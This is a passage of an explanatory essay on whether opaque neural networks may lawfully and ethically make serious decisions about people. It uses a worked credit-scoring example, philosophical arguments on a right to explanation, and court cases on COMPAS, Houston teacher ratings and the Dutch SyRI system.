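# Legal and ethical limits on using neural networks that cannot be explained

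## What makes a neural network opaque, and when that matters

A neural network is a statistical model that turns inputs, such as the entries in a credit file, into an output, such as a probability of default, by passing them through layers of small arithmetic units. Training adjusts the units' numerical weights until the outputs fit a large set of past cases. Neural networks often predict well, but the people who build and use them may be unable to trace a particular output to reasons they understand. This is usually called opacity. Lawyers, regulators and philosophers object to it most when the output seriously affects someone, as when a bank refuses a loan or an authority stops a benefit.

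A neural network can be opaque even though its owner's staff can print out every weight. A network small enough to work through by hand shows why the weights may still not explain the output.

### How a network computes a score

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, writes the basic building block as W₂·σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The weights W₁ and constants b₁ turn the list of inputs, h, into several weighted sums. The nonlinear function σ transforms each sum, and W₂ and b₂ combine the results into the output. A common choice for σ is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each weighted sum with its ReLU makes one hidden unit, and larger networks stack many such blocks. The function σ means that a unit can contribute nothing for some applicants and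 a great deal for others. Without it, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

Take a lender that predicts default, in per cent, from two facts. The input m is 1 if the applicant has missed payments and 0 if not, and u is 1 if the applicant uses a high share of the limit on a credit card and 0 if not. The lender's network has three hidden units:

predicted default = 5 + 7·ReLU(m) + 3·ReLU(u) + 20·ReLU(m + u − 1)

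The lender refuses anyone whose predicted default is above 15 per cent.

| Missed payments (m) | High card use (u) | ReLU(m) | ReLU(u) | ReLU(m + u − 1) | Predicted default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | accept |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12% | accept |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8% | accept |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 35% | refuse |

The third unit adds 20 points if both marks are present and otherwise stays at zero. High card use therefore adds 3 points for an applicant with a clean payment record and 23 for one with missed payments. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

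### What a scorecard cannot reproduce

Lenders have long used a simpler tool, the scorecard, which assigns points to each of an applicant's characteristics and adds them up. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), scorecards built by logistic regression had become the industry's default by the 1990s and remain so in regulated retail lending. The points for one characteristic do not depend on the others. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the example of an applicant who uses 85 per cent of the available credit. A conventional scorecard gives that figure the same value whether the applicant has a fifteen-year file without a late payment or a two-year file with recent arrears.

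Such a model cannot copy the lender's network. An additive scorecard has the form a + b·m + c·u, so missed payments must add the same amount, b, whatever the card use. In the table they add 7 points when card use is low (12 − 5) and 27 when it is high (35 − 8). If the lender chooses a, b and c to match the first three rows, the scorecard gives 5 + 7 + 3 = 15 per cent for the applicant with both missed payments and high card use. That is not above the threshold, so the lender would refuse nobody. If the lender instead uses least squares to find the closest overall fit, with equal numbers of applicants in the four rows, the scorecard gives 0, 17, 13 and 30 per cent. The lender would then refuse the applicant with both, but also the applicant with missed payments alone, whose risk the network estimates at 12 per cent.

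Real scorecards do somewhat better because they add points on the scale of log odds (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) rather than percentages. Adding log odds means multiplying odds, so the first three rows imply odds of (12/88) × (8/92) ÷ (5/95), or about 0.225, for the applicant with both marks. That is a default risk of 18 per cent. Part of the jump therefore comes from the choice of scale, and in this case the scorecard reaches the same decision as the network. Its risk estimate is still only about half of 35 per cent, which would matter to a lender that also sets interest rates by risk.

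Anyone who knows about the interaction can repair the scorecard by adding a line, "both marks present: 20 points", but it is hard to know which lines to add when there are many inputs. Thirty inputs form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and a network can represent an interaction within any of them without anyone specifying it.

### From three units to thousands

The lender's network is not opaque, because a patient reader can check all of it in a few minutes and describe its behaviour in one sentence. A network does not have to be much larger before this becomes difficult. *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning* (2025) tested a network with four hidden layers of 4, 4, 6 and 8 ReLU units, which is tiny by current standards. It has 88 weights between the hidden layers alone. For a given customer, each of its 22 units outputs either zero or a positive number, and each pattern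 of zero and positive units amounts to a different weighted sum of the inputs. There are about four million possible patterns, although real customers would produce only some of them. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) puts current language and multimodal models at hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, and notes that even full access to the weights may not reveal what led to a specific output.

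Reading a network unit by unit also fails because units in large networks often have no obvious name, unlike the lender's third unit, which can be called "both marks present". Barez and colleagues describe single units that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. A list of labelled units would therefore mislead, whatever the cause of this mixing. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has units, so the features must share units. Their survey treats this as a hypothesis and cites work in which mixed units arose even when the network had enough units for every feature.

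*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) examines how hard it is for a computer to find one kind of explanation, the smallest set of inputs that settles a decision. A set settles a decision if no permitted change in the remaining inputs could reverse it. In the lender's case, a clean payment record settles the acceptance of the applicant with high card use, since the prediction cannot rise above 8 per cent whatever u is. For the refused applicant, neither input is enough alone, so the smallest set contains both. In networks without interactions, the number of checks needed to find this set grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Refaeli and colleagues proved that when a network contains interactions, even among a small fixed number of inputs at a time, the search requires exponentially many checks in the worst case, under standard assumptions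 about computational difficulty. They also found workable methods for networks whose interactions are sparse.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that Barez and colleagues survey, try to recover the algorithm inside a network. They have had successes, but their accounts are often incomplete, and the effort grows steeply with the size of the model. In one example from the survey, a team explained in 2023 how networks had learned group operations, a topic from algebra. In 2024 a second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third showed that both had missed part of the algorithm. The first two explanations fell short even though the task, unlike predicting loan default, has a known mathematical structure. Most of the methods also come from work on language models, so a lender cannot simply apply them to a network for tabular credit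 data.

The lender's jump to 35 per cent is a deliberately strong example, and not every credit network has many important interactions. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) examined two public credit datasets and found only a handful of interactions worth keeping, all of them weak. It also found that the black-box model was no better than an additive one.

### Secrecy, lack of training, and scale

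Size is only one reason why people cannot follow a model. In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, a lack of technical training in the people looking at the model, and the way machine learning works at scale. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adopts her central point, that different sources call for different remedies.

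All three kinds of opacity could affect the lender's applicants. The lender might treat the numbers 7, 3 and 20 as a trade secret, and disclosing them would solve that problem. But disclosure would help only applicants who can read a formula with ReLU in it, so the rest would need training or an expert to help them. Neither remedy works for a network of a thousand units, because even the lender's own engineers, who have all the weights and know the mathematics, cannot give a reason for its decisions.

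*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers bear some responsibility for technical opacity because they control its extent through their choice of algorithm. They may also benefit from it, since an inscrutable model can help them avoid accountability. A lender that uses its model's complexity as an excuse has usually chosen that complexity. How far this counts against the lender depends on how much less accurate a simpler model would have been.

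*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of the learned prediction function from that of the learning process that produced it. Someone can read the 20 in the lender's formula without knowing why training produced that number, or whether a second run from a different starting point would have produced 12. A refused applicant is mainly concerned with the function, but someone who has to judge whether the lender built the model soundly also has to ask about the process.

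### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Researchers do not agree on the words for the opposite of opacity. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for ordering explanation methods, finds three camps in the literature. Some authors hold that a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain it, some hold roughly the converse, and some use the two words interchangeably. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) offers a workable division. It defines transparency as the disclosure of what a system is and does, and interpretability as a quality of the model itself. Explanations are accounts that people give of the particular outputs or overall behaviour of a model too complex to follow directly. Under these definitions, a lender could be fully transparent about a network that nobody can interpret, or keep an interpretable scorecard secret.

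Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses "transparency" differently, to mean an understanding of a model's mechanism, and divides it into three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it converges to a unique solution. The lender's network passes the first two tests. A linear model with thousands of inputs fails the first, and one with heavily engineered inputs fails the second. Lipton concludes that linear models are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact network can be easier to follow than an unwieldy linear model or a deep decision tree. A rule against "neural networks" would therefore cover different models from a rule against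 models nobody can follow.

A model that is not interpretable can only be explained post hoc, by a second procedure applied after training. Some methods, such as Shapley values, divide the output among the inputs. Others look for a counterfactual, a small change that would have reversed the decision. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that the reason was "missed payments". This is partly true, since without them the prediction would have been 8 per cent. But the network accepts other people with missed payments, and the stated reason leaves out the combination of inputs that led to the refusal. Lipton warns that explanations designed to satisfy their audience may be plausible but misleading. He adds that people's explanations are no better, since admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality"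 for choices that concealed discrimination.

Different audiences also want different explanations. Yeo, van der Heever and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI*, distinguish local explanations of one outcome from global explanations of how the whole model works. A person whose card application has failed typically wants a local explanation, while developers and regulators need a global one. Professionals also disagree about how much information is enough. Yeo and colleagues report a study in which supervisory authorities considered every type of information about a model relevant, while banks considered only some types relevant.

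### Where opacity matters, and the forms a limit can take

The demand for an explanation arises when a decision can do serious harm and the person affected has little power to avoid it. Nobody is owed an explanation for a streaming service's film suggestion. Lipton names medicine, criminal justice and finance, and also mentions filtering job applicants. Insurance and public benefits belong here too, since a person may depend on either and be unable to go elsewhere.

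A model that tests well can still cause harm in these areas. Lipton describes a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive, and measuring the model's accuracy on past cases could not have revealed the mistake.

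Limits on opaque models take three forms, which protect different people. The bluntest is a ban on using a kind of model for a given purpose, however well it predicts. In their credit-scoring paper *Explaining Explainability*, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) raise the open question of whether the law should restrict opaque systems even where they clearly outperform transparent ones. Under such a rule, a lender would have to give up any network its staff could not understand and accept whatever errors the replacement made.

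A duty to explain a decision entitles the affected person to an explanation but does not restrict the choice of model. The duty may require the actual grounds for the refusal, here the combination of missed payments and high card use, or only information about how the system works and what role it played. The refused applicant would learn very little about the 35 per cent from a general description of the network.

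A lender owes its supervisor a duty to understand the model before using it on any applicant. The lender would have to show, for example, that its data contained enough people with both marks to support the extra 20 points. This duty is separate from the duty to explain a refusal to the applicant. A lender could give a refused applicant the correct ground without ever having checked its data. It could also satisfy its supervisor by testing the network thoroughly, but then send a refusal without reasons, which would leave the applicant with nothing to contest.

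## The ethical argument against decisions nobody can explain

Critics of opaque models often argue that it is wrong to refuse people loans, or to stop their benefits, if nobody can say why. Many people find this obvious, but the argument has several steps, and each is open to dispute:

1. Anyone who makes a serious decision about a person owes that person the means to understand and contest it.
2. A person cannot understand or contest a decision without the reasons for it.
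3. An opaque neural network cannot supply those reasons.
4. Therefore an opaque neural network should not make serious decisions about people.

The UK House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence came close to endorsing this conclusion in a 2018 report, which Zerilli, Knott and colleagues quote in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018). The committee opposed any system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, and accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks.

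In this argument, "reasons" can mean either the calculation that led to an output or the grounds that justify a decision. If an applicant needs the grounds to contest a refusal, but the network lacks only a readable calculation, the argument's conclusion does not follow.

### What the decision-maker owes

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) defends premise 1 by appealing to the interests of the person affected. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. used to identify poorly performing teachers as part of a school reform that began in 2009. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. They lacked what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them under an institution's rules.

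This ability consists of influencing the rules, planning to satisfy them, and challenging mistakes. For example, the lender's small network refused the applicant because she combined missed payments with high card use. She might argue that payments missed during a hospital stay should not count. If she knew that card use mattered, she might pay down her balance, which would cut her predicted risk of default from 35 to 12 per cent. Or she might show that the missed payments were someone else's.

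An interest in informed self-advocacy does not automatically amount to a right. Building on T. M. Scanlon's work, Vredenburgh argues that a right must protect an important and widespread interest from a threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. She thinks informed self-advocacy is important enough in institutions that are hierarchical and hard to avoid, because people who cannot escape a rule need at least a chance to comply with it. Lending institutions can be like this, because people in a society built on private property need to borrow to carry out their plans.

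The harder question is whether useful explanations would cost too much. A simple explanation may leave out what the person needs, a detailed one may be useless without an expert, and tailoring one to each applicant would be very expensive. Vredenburgh argues that decision-makers should state their rules in general terms, give the main grounds for them, and provide free experts to help people use this information. Welfare claimants in Indiana had such help before the state automated its eligibility process. A claimant who received a notice reading "failure to cooperate" could call a caseworker and find out which document or signature was missing.

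Knowing a system's general rule is sometimes enough to expose a mistake. An Australian government system known as Robodebt looked for people who had earned too much in some fortnight to qualify for the benefits they had received. It estimated fortnightly income by spreading annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing for the rest of the year would appear to earn $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights in which they had rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed explanation of their own case.

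The right Vredenburgh defends is more modest than premise 1 may suggest. The refused applicant would learn that the lender turns away people with both missed payments and high card use, why it does so, and which habits generally help borrowers repay. The lender would not have to show how its network arrived at 35 per cent. Vredenburgh also accepts that a simplified rule for a very complex model may be somewhat inaccurate, and takes seriously the worry that it could give people a false sense of understanding.

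Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) starts from the decision-maker's power, which he defines as one-way control over other people's prospects, options and attitudes. He argues that good results alone do not make it permissible to use power to govern. The powerful must also follow proper procedures and have the right to be in charge. Under what Lazar calls the publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether the powerful meet these conditions.

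Lazar illustrates this with a town that picks 100 residents at random to issue penalties for littering, but notifies them privately and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, the passer-by cannot check whether the resident has the authority to give that order. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give these residents any authority.

Lazar argues that decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the refused applicant. They usually have to explain the decision system rather than each decision, and they don't have to give a technical account of the model. In his view, they should explain which rules the system applied, what data it used, whether it treated like cases alike, and who was responsible. They should also say whether a trivial change in the data, or an arbitrary choice between equally good models,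 would have reversed the result.

Lazar argues that power must be visibly legitimate to be legitimate. One could object that a tribunal that follows its rules behind closed doors has still followed them. Lazar replies that social relations depend partly on how people understand them, so citizens who cannot tell whether officials treat them as equals do not have equal relations with them. This reply is more convincing for a system of government than for a single refused loan.

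It is also unclear how many lenders govern anyone. Lazar counts decisions about creditworthiness as exercises of power, but his main examples of governing are state agencies and large digital platforms. One bank among many sets rules only for its own loans, so a company whose credit score every bank relied on would fit his argument much better.

### Whether accuracy, audit and appeal would be enough

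Perhaps people need protection from bad decisions more than they need reasons. *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) argues that the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. If accuracy tests, audits and appeals could protect people from bad decisions, premise 2 would be false.

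Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest mark, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. No employer had explained its decision, but what the friend told Behm was enough to start the challenge.

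Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer used the score as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful proxy. This is true, but access to a lawyer might help her as much as an explanation would, and Vredenburgh wants people to have both.

Audits can reveal patterns that no individual could see. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a hiring procedure as suspect if one group's selection rate is four fifths or less of the highest group's. If an employer hires 50 of every 100 men who apply and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 70 per cent, and the employer has to justify its practice. The audit therefore still leads to a demand for reasons, but from the employer rather than its model. An audit would also not help an applicant whose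 own file contained a mistake.

An applicant can sometimes win an appeal without being told the reasons for the decision. If the record of missed payments is wrong, she only needs to see the record. She would soon find the error if the network used only two inputs, but with several hundred she would have to know which ones had counted against her. She could instead ask a member of staff to reconsider the application without the network, and that person would have to give reasons for the new decision. As Vredenburgh points out, an appeals process is also of little use to people who cannot tell whether they should appeal.

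The best case for relying on accuracy alone comes from medicine. The philosopher Alex John London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain. Doctors have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and are still uncertain how it works. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a trial showing that a treatment works is usually better evidence than a theory of why it should work. Trusting theory has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were mistaken.

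London concludes that a general preference for explainable models would harm patients wherever those models were less accurate. He would instead restrict each system to the task for which tests had shown it to be reliable. On this view, the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk was sound for predicting deaths under standard care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care.

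Lazar responds that the argument would also excuse a wise and benign dictator. He adds that medicine has three features often missing elsewhere. Researchers can verify a treatment in randomised trials, patients in a good health system have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing.

Verification is harder in lending because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could lend to a random sample of them, but it would lose money on many of the loans. The lender and the applicant also want different things. The lender refuses everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 15 per cent, which makes commercial sense if a default costs it about 5.7 times what it earns on a repaid loan (0.85 ÷ 0.15). That calculation leaves out any harm the refusal does to the applicant. Even if the network's estimates are exactly right, 84 of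 every 100 people refused at a predicted risk of 16 per cent would have repaid. Accuracy therefore gives an applicant less reason to accept a refusal than it gives a patient to accept a treatment, because the lender's accuracy mostly protects the lender.

London's warning still partly applies here. A less accurate model would also lead lenders to reject people who would have repaid, so requiring explainability may harm borrowers as well as lenders. Even so, premise 2 is much stronger for the borrower than for the patient.

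### Whether human deciders are any less opaque

Premise 3 is a reason to keep people in charge only if people can supply what networks cannot. Zerilli and colleagues doubt that they can. They cite a researcher's view that human credit checkers are influenced by their first few seconds with an applicant and by how much they like the person, so a well-groomed applicant has a better chance than a dishevelled one. An officer would not give these reasons in a refusal letter. Judges' decisions are also hard to scrutinise, because appeal courts rarely overturn their use of discretion or their view of a witness's credibility.

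The quality of a reason may also matter less than people suppose. Zerilli and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment in which people tried to push into a queue for a photocopier. They succeeded more often if they added "because I have to make copies", which explained nothing.

According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

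Zerilli and colleagues still see value in explanations, but want algorithms to meet the same standard as people. They describe that standard using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which explains behaviour by beliefs, desires and reasons. We can explain why Mary stays at home on Saturday by saying that she is saving for a house, without describing her neurons. They argue that an algorithm's owner should likewise be able to state the main factors in a decision and their weight, without describing the algorithm's "innards". In one of their examples, taken from a study of whether people see algorithmic decisions as just, a car insurance customer is told that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had taken place at night.

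In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard argument to two premises and rejects it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want it to be more transparent. The second premise looks weak, because if loan officers and networks are equally opaque, one could just as well demand more transparency from both.

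*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends a higher standard for machines. It discusses the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An automated stability system received a false reading from one faulty sensor and pushed the aircraft's nose down. In terms of the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That account is useless to investigators, who need to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor.

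Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that engineers can often give a design explanation for an algorithm, while neuroscience cannot yet give one for most human decisions. People also choose how to build algorithms and can change them, so they bear more responsibility for an algorithm's design than for how someone else's brain works. Günther and Kasirzadeh treat the higher standard of explanation for algorithms than for people as a default that other considerations can override, for instance if applying it would prevent a breakthrough. They also question whether an explanation from the intentional stance is always available, even for a system that works properly.

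The aircraft example shows why design matters, but not that a large neural network could meet the higher standard. Investigators could identify the fault in the stability system, whereas a bank's engineers may be unable to say why a large network refused someone. The argument from responsibility is more useful here because it gives a bank a reason to choose a model its engineers can examine.

Scale might also justify a double standard. Lazar observes that the head of a company whose software informs bail decisions can influence them in dozens of jurisdictions, which no individual could previously do outside the proper legal channels. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people, such as the judges of a supreme court, also affect millions. They say the standard should depend on how much is at stake, whoever decides. They would have independent reviewers check results in sensitive areas such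 as parole, and accept a simple certificate for something like a web search engine. But far more is at stake when a network handles a million loan applications than when an officer handles a thousand, so even a single standard would demand more of the network.

Neural networks and human officials are opaque in different ways. A bank can rerun its network on the same application as often as it likes, changing one entry to see whether the decision changes. It cannot repeat this test properly on a loan officer, who would remember the first version of the file. However, the officer can give a reason and answer for it. Lazar notes that officials can explain their procedure, evidence and rationale without revealing their private motives. If the officer writes "missed payments", the applicant can look for customers with missed payments whom the bank accepted, and ask what the difference was. She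 can test the stated reason even if the officer's real motive was personal dislike.

A bank that uses a network can also give a reason for its decisions, as long as the reason fits what the network does. For the lender's three-unit network, "we refuse people with both missed payments and high card use" fits every decision. If the best simple rule for a larger network matched 95 of every 100 decisions, the other five decisions would contradict the rule the bank stated.

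Some newer systems write out their reasoning in words, but this may not refute premise 3 altogether. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* separates two cases. On some problems, the system cannot reach an answer without writing out the steps, so the text is part of how it decides. On simpler tasks, such as spotting an obvious abnormality on an X-ray, it may explain itself only because it has learned to, and it could stop doing so. Its written reasons on these tasks may have little to do with the decision.

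### From missing reasons to a ban

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing outweighs what the decision-maker owes. Vredenburgh rejects a general ban because accurate but complex models can help distribute benefits fairly. She would rule out an opaque procedure where the stakes are high, where it distributes harms or things people are entitled to, and where people have no opportunity to learn how to comply. For other high-stakes benefits, she would accept more abstract explanations, provided all applicants had an equal chance of understanding the criteria.

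The conclusion also applies only to networks that make decisions, not to networks that advise the people who make them. A lender might therefore ask an officer to read each file alongside the network's score. This helps if the officer forms a judgement and can defend it, but an officer who only repeats the score still cannot explain the decision to the applicant. The lender could also replace the network with an interpretable model, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urges for all high-stakes decisions.

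### A diagnosis, a loan and a fraud alert

The strength of the argument depends on the setting. Suppose a network with an excellent record in trials flags a tumour on a scan in which no radiologist can see anything. The patient would probably want a biopsy more than an explanation, and the biopsy would show whether the network was right. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, the head of breast imaging at Massachusetts General Hospital says that a deep learning model already processes all 50,000 of the hospital's yearly screening mammograms and passes its results to the radiologist.

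This case casts doubt on premise 2, since the patient can check the diagnosis without knowing the reasons for it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling argument against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explainability. If the hospital instead used a network to decide who should go without a scarce treatment, the patient's interests would no longer match the hospital's, and she could not use a biopsy to check whether the decision was fair.

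A refused borrower has no equivalent of the biopsy, and the lender does not share her aims, so premises 1 and 2 both hold fairly well. Vredenburgh suggests, however, that a personal explanation matters less where lenders use a variety of scoring models, because someone who fails under one may pass under another. The loan case mainly casts doubt on premise 3. The lender can give true and usable reasons for its small network's refusals, so "cannot supply reasons" is too strong as a claim about all neural networks. The claim may still hold for larger networks, depending on whether anyone can produce an explanation that is faithful to the model.

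Explaining a fraud alert to the person affected may defeat the alert's purpose. If a bank announces that its network looks for several small purchases followed by a large one, thieves will avoid that pattern. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* lists such gaming among the objections to full transparency, along with the loss of privacy if datasets become public and the loss of companies' competitive edge. The case makes premise 1 harder to defend, because the bank would have to give dishonest customers the same explanation it owes honest ones.

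Lazar's partial answer is that decision-makers can give explanations in confidence to representatives of the political community, to which he thinks they chiefly owe them, as an army can explain its operations to a parliamentary committee without informing the enemy. The representatives can then check the system, but this does not help a customer whose account is frozen or a claimant whose benefit has stopped.

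To defend herself, a benefit claimant flagged for fraud needs to know what the authority thinks she did. She may not need to know how the system detects fraud. The rule against fraud is public, so secrecy about detection does not prevent anyone from complying with it. If the authority suspects her of working while claiming unemployment benefit, she can answer with bank statements or a letter from the supposed employer, without learning which pattern in her file set off the alert. But if the authority has only a high score from its network, and no allegation it can put into words, she has nothing to answer.

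## When a public authority decides by an unexplained model

A benefit claimant who is given only a fraud score as the case against her may have a stronger legal complaint than a borrower who is refused a loan, because the state scored her. Public authorities generally have to treat people fairly when taking something from them, and to justify their decisions if challenged in court. Judges developed both duties long before authorities used statistical models, and have only recently had to apply them to unexplained scores.

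### The right to a hearing and the duty to give reasons

The US Constitution bars states from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. "Property" includes possessions and some jobs and benefits. A judge first asks whether the person stands to lose something the Constitution protects, and then what procedure the state owes her. At a minimum, she must have a chance to be heard at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner. To decide whether the state owes her more, judges consider how much she could lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision, and how much an extra safeguard would help and what it would cost.

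Federal agencies must also give reasons for their decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court must set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". The agency has to show that it examined the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its decision. Courts accept only the reasons the agency acted on, not justifications its lawyers thought of later.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin sentence

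Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe had designed to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment. COMPAS rates people from one to ten on their risk of offending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools", and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

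Loomis could see his scores but not how COMPAS had arrived at them, because Northpointe treated the method as a trade secret. His expert pointed out that a judge could not tell whether the tool compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how it used a defendant's sex. Loomis said that it treated sex as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with other men. Loomis argued that using such a score violated his due process right to be sentenced on accurate information.

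The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including one showing that he had been arrested 12 times. He could have corrected a wrong answer or argued that other facts made the score misleading.

This would have helped Loomis with a mistake in the inputs but not with one in the weights. If COMPAS gave those 12 arrests far too much weight, he had no way to find out. Bradley responded by limiting how judges may use a score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing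 a score must include a warning to the judge that the method is secret, that nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.

The court upheld Loomis's sentence, largely because the trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed exactly the same one without COMPAS. That is hard to verify, because he had cited the tool when he ruled out probation. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The lawyers on both sides could answer few of the justices' questions about it, and the court had turned down Northpointe's offer of a brief. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

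### Teacher ratings that nobody in Houston could check

From 2011, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compared the improvement in their students' test results with the state average. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a system called EVAAS and divided each by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

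Nine teachers and their union sued. SAS would not reveal its equations or source code to the teachers or the district, so even the district could not see how the scores were calculated (Education Week, 2017), and it did not audit them. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would, but still could not reproduce the scores. Finding a mistake might not have helped a teacher anyway, because the district told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other scores.

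In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' due process claim to go ahead. Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court had held that their hearings were unfair because their urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested, even though the controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and had been able to question its director. Smith concluded that the teachers likewise needed a way to verify their scores, which the district's general information about EVAAS did not give them. He did not think SAS had to publish its secrets, but he concluded that the district should drop any policy that could work only with a secret algorithm that denied people due process.

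The teachers were entitled to verify only "accuracy," by which Smith meant that SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. They lost on the separate question of whether the method measured good teaching. The Constitution requires only that a policy be a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim, and a policy that uses an imprecise measure can meet that standard.

The district argued, much as Wisconsin had, that the score was only one factor among several. Smith found this impossible to believe because the district aimed to remove 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective and had removed between 20 and 25 per cent of them in each of three years. The parties settled in October 2017, before the court had finally decided the claim. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district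 had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### Welfare-fraud scoring in the Netherlands

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to look for benefit and tax fraud. It linked files from municipalities, the tax office and other bodies, which could cover 17 categories of data. It gave people points for each sign of possible fraud, such as a bank balance that had grown very quickly within a year, with more points for rarer signs. If someone's total passed a cut-off, analysts checked the match and could issue a "risk report", which marked the person as worth investigating and could stay on file for two years.

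The government did not tell people when it had flagged them, although they could ask. It also kept the indicators and the risk model secret, even from the judges, because it said people would otherwise adapt their behaviour. The judges therefore could not establish what kind of system SyRI was. The government called it a simple decision tree, while the civil society groups that had sued said it used deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many layers. The judges assumed that the government was not using deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

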